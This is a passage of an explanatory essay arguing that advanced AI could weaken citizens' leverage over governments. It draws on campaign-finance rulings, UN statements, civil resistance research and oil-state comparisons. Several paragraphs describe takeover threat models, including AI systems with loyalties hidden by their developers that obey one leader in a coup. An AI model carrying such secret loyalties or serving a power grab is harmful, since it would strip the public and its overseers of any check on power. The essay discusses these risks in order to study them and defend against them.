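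This can happen without anyone planning it, because companies that keep people in charge lose business to companies that don't, and states fear falling behind their rivals. Companies can then spend some of their profits from automation on lobbying against limits to it. Kulveit and colleagues think this could leave people unable to meet even their basic needs in a very rich economy, as AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. They also say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop it.

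*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares the incentives created by advanced AI to those created by oil, which often lets rulers grow rich without investing in their people. A government pays for schools and roads partly because educated people with good transport produce more and pay more tax. If its income came from AI companies instead, that spending would bring no financial return. Because AI does not run out as oil does, the government would also have less reason than an oil state to develop other sources of income.

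In both accounts, people can lose power without anyone deliberately taking it. *Extreme power concentration* (Hadshar, 2025), an article for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, also considers deliberate takeovers. Large projects have always required many people's cooperation. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 people at its peak. A small group with a large AI workforce would not need that cooperation. It could stage a coup if military AI systems obeyed a particular leader or had loyalties that their developers had hidden.

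Hadshar also describes a slower route, in which elections still happen but the economy changes so fast between them that voters have little influence. This would be a large change from today, when no company earns even 1% of world output.

### Objections to the argument

States have often needed people's labour without giving them rights. Slave owners depended on slaves, and the Soviet Union needed its workers and soldiers as much as any democracy did. Being needed helps people only if they can withhold what the ruler needs, or threaten to. These cases weaken the historical argument that people gain rights because they are needed. They don't weaken the prediction that people could lose rights if AI replaces their labour, because they would then have nothing to withhold.

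Pensioners are a better counterexample. They pay relatively little tax and would make poor soldiers, yet governments in rich democracies spend more on them than on almost anyone else, largely because they vote. So the vote can be powerful by itself. But pensioners live among working people who expect to retire and want elections to continue. No country has yet tested whether elections survive when nearly everyone is in the same economic position as pensioners.

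Workers could also keep their leverage for a long time if a few jobs proved hard to automate. In October 2024, about 45,000 American dockworkers went on strike for three days and won an offer of a 62% pay rise over six years, because much of the country's trade had to pass through their ports. They also demanded limits on automated cranes, presumably because they knew automation would weaken their leverage. Only the people in such jobs would have this leverage, and they might not use it to help everyone else.

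Hadshar mentions several forces that could counter a concentration of power. Competition between developers could give ordinary people access to excellent AI, which might help them organize and monitor officials. Most of today's powerful people would also lose if one small group took over, so they have reasons to prevent it. These are good reasons to doubt that a handful of people will take over, but they are less reassuring about a country where a few thousand owners compete with one another and agree only that taxes should be low.

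Veitch argues that autonomous AI will eventually make authoritarian governments less secure, because it has no loyalty or sense of honour for them to appeal to, and hackers could turn it against them. They would also face many more redundant and resentful citizens. But resentment threatens a government only if people can act on it, and a regime that could not fully control its AI would not necessarily return power to its citizens.

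The argument is a forecast, and its supporters offer only analogies as evidence. The fiscal part is the most credible because it requires only a large fall in labour's share of income. The claim that governments could do without soldiers and officials holds only if machines become much more capable and governments are willing to trust them.

### What political rights offer in reply

Human rights law protects the means people use to resist. The Covenant on civil and political rights protects the right to vote (article 25), peaceful assembly (article 21) and the right to form associations, including trade unions (article 22). Article 8 of the Covenant on social rights adds a right to strike, as long as strikers follow national law.

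In its 1996 comment on article 25, the Human Rights Committee said that states may reasonably limit campaign spending where this is necessary to prevent "disproportionate expenditure" from undermining voters' free choice or distorting the democratic process. The comment does not require limits or suggest an amount. An advocate could argue that states have a duty to limit spending, because equal suffrage and an "effective opportunity" to take part mean little if one donor pays for most of a campaign.

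When the United States ratified the Covenant on civil and political rights, it declared that American judges could not apply the treaty's main articles without further legislation. An American voter therefore cannot sue under article 25 to limit AI companies' political spending.

The right to strike protects workers from punishment for stopping work, but a strike puts little pressure on an employer who doesn't need them. If software could take over a call centre's work within an hour, its staff could strike without being punished and still win nothing. Freedom of association would remain useful because people without jobs can form tenants' unions, parties and campaigns, but these groups would have to win through elections and publicity.

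### Canada and the United States on political spending

Whether a government may limit political spending depends on the country's constitution. In *Harper v. Canada* (2004), Stephen Harper, then the leader of a conservative campaign group, challenged a law that barred individuals and groups other than candidates and parties from spending more than C$3,000 on election advertising in one district or C$150,000 across the country. The Supreme Court of Canada agreed that the law restricted free expression but upheld it by six votes to three. The majority reasoned that without limits the rich could dominate the debate and drown out other speakers. It accepted that parliament could act on a reasonable fear of this without scientific proof.

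The US Supreme Court took the opposite view in *Citizens United v. Federal Election Commission* (2010). A conservative non-profit corporation wanted to distribute a film critical of Hillary Clinton during the 2008 primaries. The law banned corporations and unions from paying, shortly before an election, for broadcasts that named a candidate. The Court voted five to four to strike down that ban and an older one on corporate campaign spending. The majority held that spending independent of a candidate does not cause corruption, and rejected the idea that the government may restrict corporate speech because great wealth could distort an election.

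Both courts regarded political spending as expression, but they disagreed about whether a fairer distribution of influence justifies limiting it. A serious argument for the American position is that a government that can limit political speech might silence its opponents. Canada's experience suggests that a democracy can manage this risk, because opposition parties have kept winning elections there, including Harper's own party in 2006.

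In the US, spending by outside groups on federal elections rose from about $340 million in 2008 to roughly $4.5 billion in 2024. The Supreme Court's 2010 ruling in *Citizens United v. FEC* did not cause all of this increase. The ruling also ended bans on corporate election spending in about half the states. *The Business of American Democracy* (Klumpp, Mialon and Williams, 2016) compares those states with the others and finds that the ruling increased Republicans' chance of winning a seat in a state's lower house by about four percentage points.

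Spending limits can also change who runs for office. Brazil introduced them for mayoral elections in 2016, using a formula that made them stricter in some towns than in very similar ones. In *Money and Politics* (2022), Avis, Ferraz and colleagues found that stricter limits increased the number of candidates, lowered their average wealth, and made incumbents less likely to be reelected.

A Canadian-style limit would stop an AI founder from buying huge numbers of advertisements during an election, but she could still lobby between elections or buy a newspaper. She could also adjust the political answers of a chatbot that half the voters used, unless the law counted those answers as advertising.

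### What Türk asked of states in 2026

In 2026, Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, described AI as a problem of power. In February, he noted that some companies have bigger budgets than small countries, and said he hoped that within five years a handful of North American companies would no longer hold most of the power over AI (Sharma's *AI must be based on inclusivity, accountability and global standards*, 2026). In July, at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, he called human rights "a check on the exercise of power" and urged political leaders to regulate in the public interest (United Nations' *Respecting, protecting and promoting human rights*).

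Volker Türk made more definite requests in his September speech to the Human Rights Council. According to UNOG's *UN High Commissioner for Human Rights Volker Türk’s Global Update*, he asked countries that host AI or belong to its supply chains to agree on red lines, and called for independent verification. In the full speech, he also defended peaceful protest, criticized digital surveillance as an increasingly powerful tool of repression, and said he wanted human rights to be central to the UN tax convention.

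He made his sharpest criticism on 19 November, at a summit in Geneva. He said that five technology companies owned more than 70% of the world's AI computing capacity, and that a select few were governing the technology of the future "in an almost mediaeval way", with virtually no checks or accountability. According to Kitson's *AI being run in a 'mediaeval' way* (2026), he wanted AI's benefits shared equitably and thought this would take regulation and accountability as well as goodwill from companies. He had also written to the leading developers to ask for effective safeguards.

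The comparison with the Middle Ages fits in one respect, because a medieval lord owned the land and governed the people on it. But Türk's practical requests were mainly about safety, impact assessments and oversight. He did not ask states to limit how much of an AI company one person may own or how much its owners may spend on politics, so a company could pass every safety test he proposed and still have enough money to influence an election.

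Türk was optimistic that people would eventually challenge unchecked power, and mentioned young people who were going offline to regain control of their lives. A boycott would do much less harm to a company that earned its money from governments and other automated businesses than to one that sold to the public.

### Rights that depend on popular leverage

The UN can only recommend, and research on treaties suggests that they work best where people are free to organize. Governments therefore respect rights mostly because of pressure at home, and much of that pressure works only because the people applying it are useful or dangerous to somebody:

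| Means of enforcement | Why a government gives way | What advanced AI might change |
|---|---|---|
| Elections | Politicians want to keep their jobs | Owners have far more to spend, and the state depends on their taxes |
| Strikes | Work stops | Machines carry on |
| Courts | Officials carry out judgments, and voters punish leaders who defy them | Automated offices might obey whoever controls their software |
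| Protest | Police and soldiers may refuse orders | Automated forces might not refuse |

In South Korea, several of these means worked together. On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. Crowds gathered outside, staff blocked the doors, and many soldiers were slow to follow orders. Within about three hours, 190 members had got in and voted unanimously to end martial law. The Constitutional Court later removed Yoon from office and attributed parliament's quick vote to citizens' resistance and the half-hearted conduct of soldiers and police. If Yoon had sent drones instead of soldiers, the same constitution might not have protected anyone.

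*Why Civil Resistance Works* (Chenoweth and Stephan, 2011) examines 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 to overthrow a government, end an occupation or break away from a state. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and violent ones 26%. Chenoweth and Stephan attribute much of the difference to nonviolent campaigns being larger. Large, varied crowds are more likely to include friends and relatives of the security forces, which makes those forces more likely to change sides. The campaigns may also have differed in other ways, since people might choose nonviolence where a government already looks weak.

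Advanced AI would create a new problem for human rights law. People without wages would need their rights to an income, a vote and protection from arbitrary power more than they do now, while their government would have fewer practical reasons to respect those rights. A court could order the government to pay a benefit, but the claimants would have few ways to make it comply.

The problem would be less severe if the rights were already secure. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes taxing the use of AI models, argues that governments should pass such taxes before they lose their incentive to do so. The same reasoning applies to spending limits, independent courts and a legal right to a share of AI income. A later government could repeal any of these, but it would have to do so openly and despite opposition from people used to them.

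States could also try to build AI systems that disobey unlawful orders. 80,000 Hours suggests training AI to follow the law and auditing models for secret loyalties. For example, a military system would not fire on a parliament, and a benefits system would carry out court orders even if the minister objected. Such systems could partly replace the safeguard that soldiers and officials now provide when they refuse unlawful orders. This would require reliable alignment methods, which do not yet exist, and someone the public trusts to check the systems.

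### What oil states show

Countries that depend on oil revenue are the closest existing test of how concentrated economic power affects political rights, because their governments need less from taxpayers. In *The Oil Curse* (2012), the political scientist Michael Ross found that oil states were about 50% more likely than other countries to have autocratic rulers.

Haber and Menaldo disputed this in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), which followed individual countries for up to two centuries and found that becoming more dependent on oil or minerals did not generally make a country less democratic. Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that the harmful effect began only in the 1970s, when governments took over oilfields from foreign companies and started to keep most of the profit. If they are right, the political effect depends on who receives the money.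 AI profits that went to private owners might not free a government from depending on its citizens, as oil profits did, but they could make it depend on the owners.

Rulers with similar oil income have treated their people very differently. Eibl and Hertog (2023), in *From Rents to Welfare*, compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea, which each received just over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell only from 263 to 109. These figures make it very hard to believe *Position*'s claim that Oman is among the oil states where most citizens live in abject poverty.

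Eibl and Hertog attribute the generosity of some oil rulers to fear of rebellion. Sultan Qaboos of Oman came to power in 1970 during a rebellion supported by a neighbouring state, and he used oil money to win people over. This gives some hope for a minimum standard of living, since a ruler who does not need workers may still pay for hospitals. But Omanis who received those hospitals could not vote the sultan out, and a ruler whose AI could detect and stop any rebellion would have less to fear than Qaboos did, and so less reason to be generous.

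The Gulf states also complicate the idea that rights follow economic usefulness. In Qatar, foreigners make up nearly nine-tenths of the population and do almost all the private-sector work, but citizens receive the free health care and secure government jobs. Citizenship has brought people more benefits there than economic usefulness has. Citizens of any country who lost their jobs to machines might therefore keep some of their claims on the state, but foreign workers would probably be sent home with nothing.

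Political rights have survived oil wealth best where they were already strong. *The Heterogeneous Effect of Oil Discoveries on Democracy* (Masi and Ricciuti, 2019) compared countries that found oil with weighted combinations of similar countries that did not. Most of the oil countries became less democratic, but those that were already highly democratic did not. Norway had been a stable democracy with honest officials for decades when it found large oil reserves in 1969. It has since saved about $1.7 trillion in a public fund, more than $300,000 for each resident, and its elections remain free.

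Norway is a less demanding test than it looks, because oil provides only about 30% of the state's revenue, compared with about 75% in Saudi Arabia, and most Norwegian adults still work and pay tax. Oil and gas workers also have leverage because they can disrupt production. In July 2022, a strike by offshore staff threatened more than half of Norway's gas exports, and the government ended it within a day by imposing arbitration. The intervention restricted the right to strike, but it also showed how much the country depended on these workers.

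Kuwait had weaker institutions, and its record is mixed. Despite the country's oil wealth, it has had an elected parliament for most of the period since 1963, and that parliament could question ministers and sometimes force them out. In May 2024 the emir dissolved it and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years, and Kuwaitis lacked the power to stop him.

Alaska's government has depended on oil more heavily than Norway's for much of its history, and its residents pay no state income tax, yet they have kept their elections and courts. In 2016 the governor cut their yearly oil dividend from about $2,050 to $1,022 per person to reduce a deficit. Alaska's highest court upheld the cut the following year because the constitution left the amount to the annual budget. Voters then elected a governor who promised much larger payments, but the legislature did not fully fund them.

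Alaskans therefore had a vote on their dividend but no enforceable right to a particular amount. Their political rights also had outside protection, because the US Constitution guarantees them and the federal government does not depend on Alaskan oil revenue. Citizens of the United States and China would have no such outside protection if AI companies came to provide most of their government's revenue.
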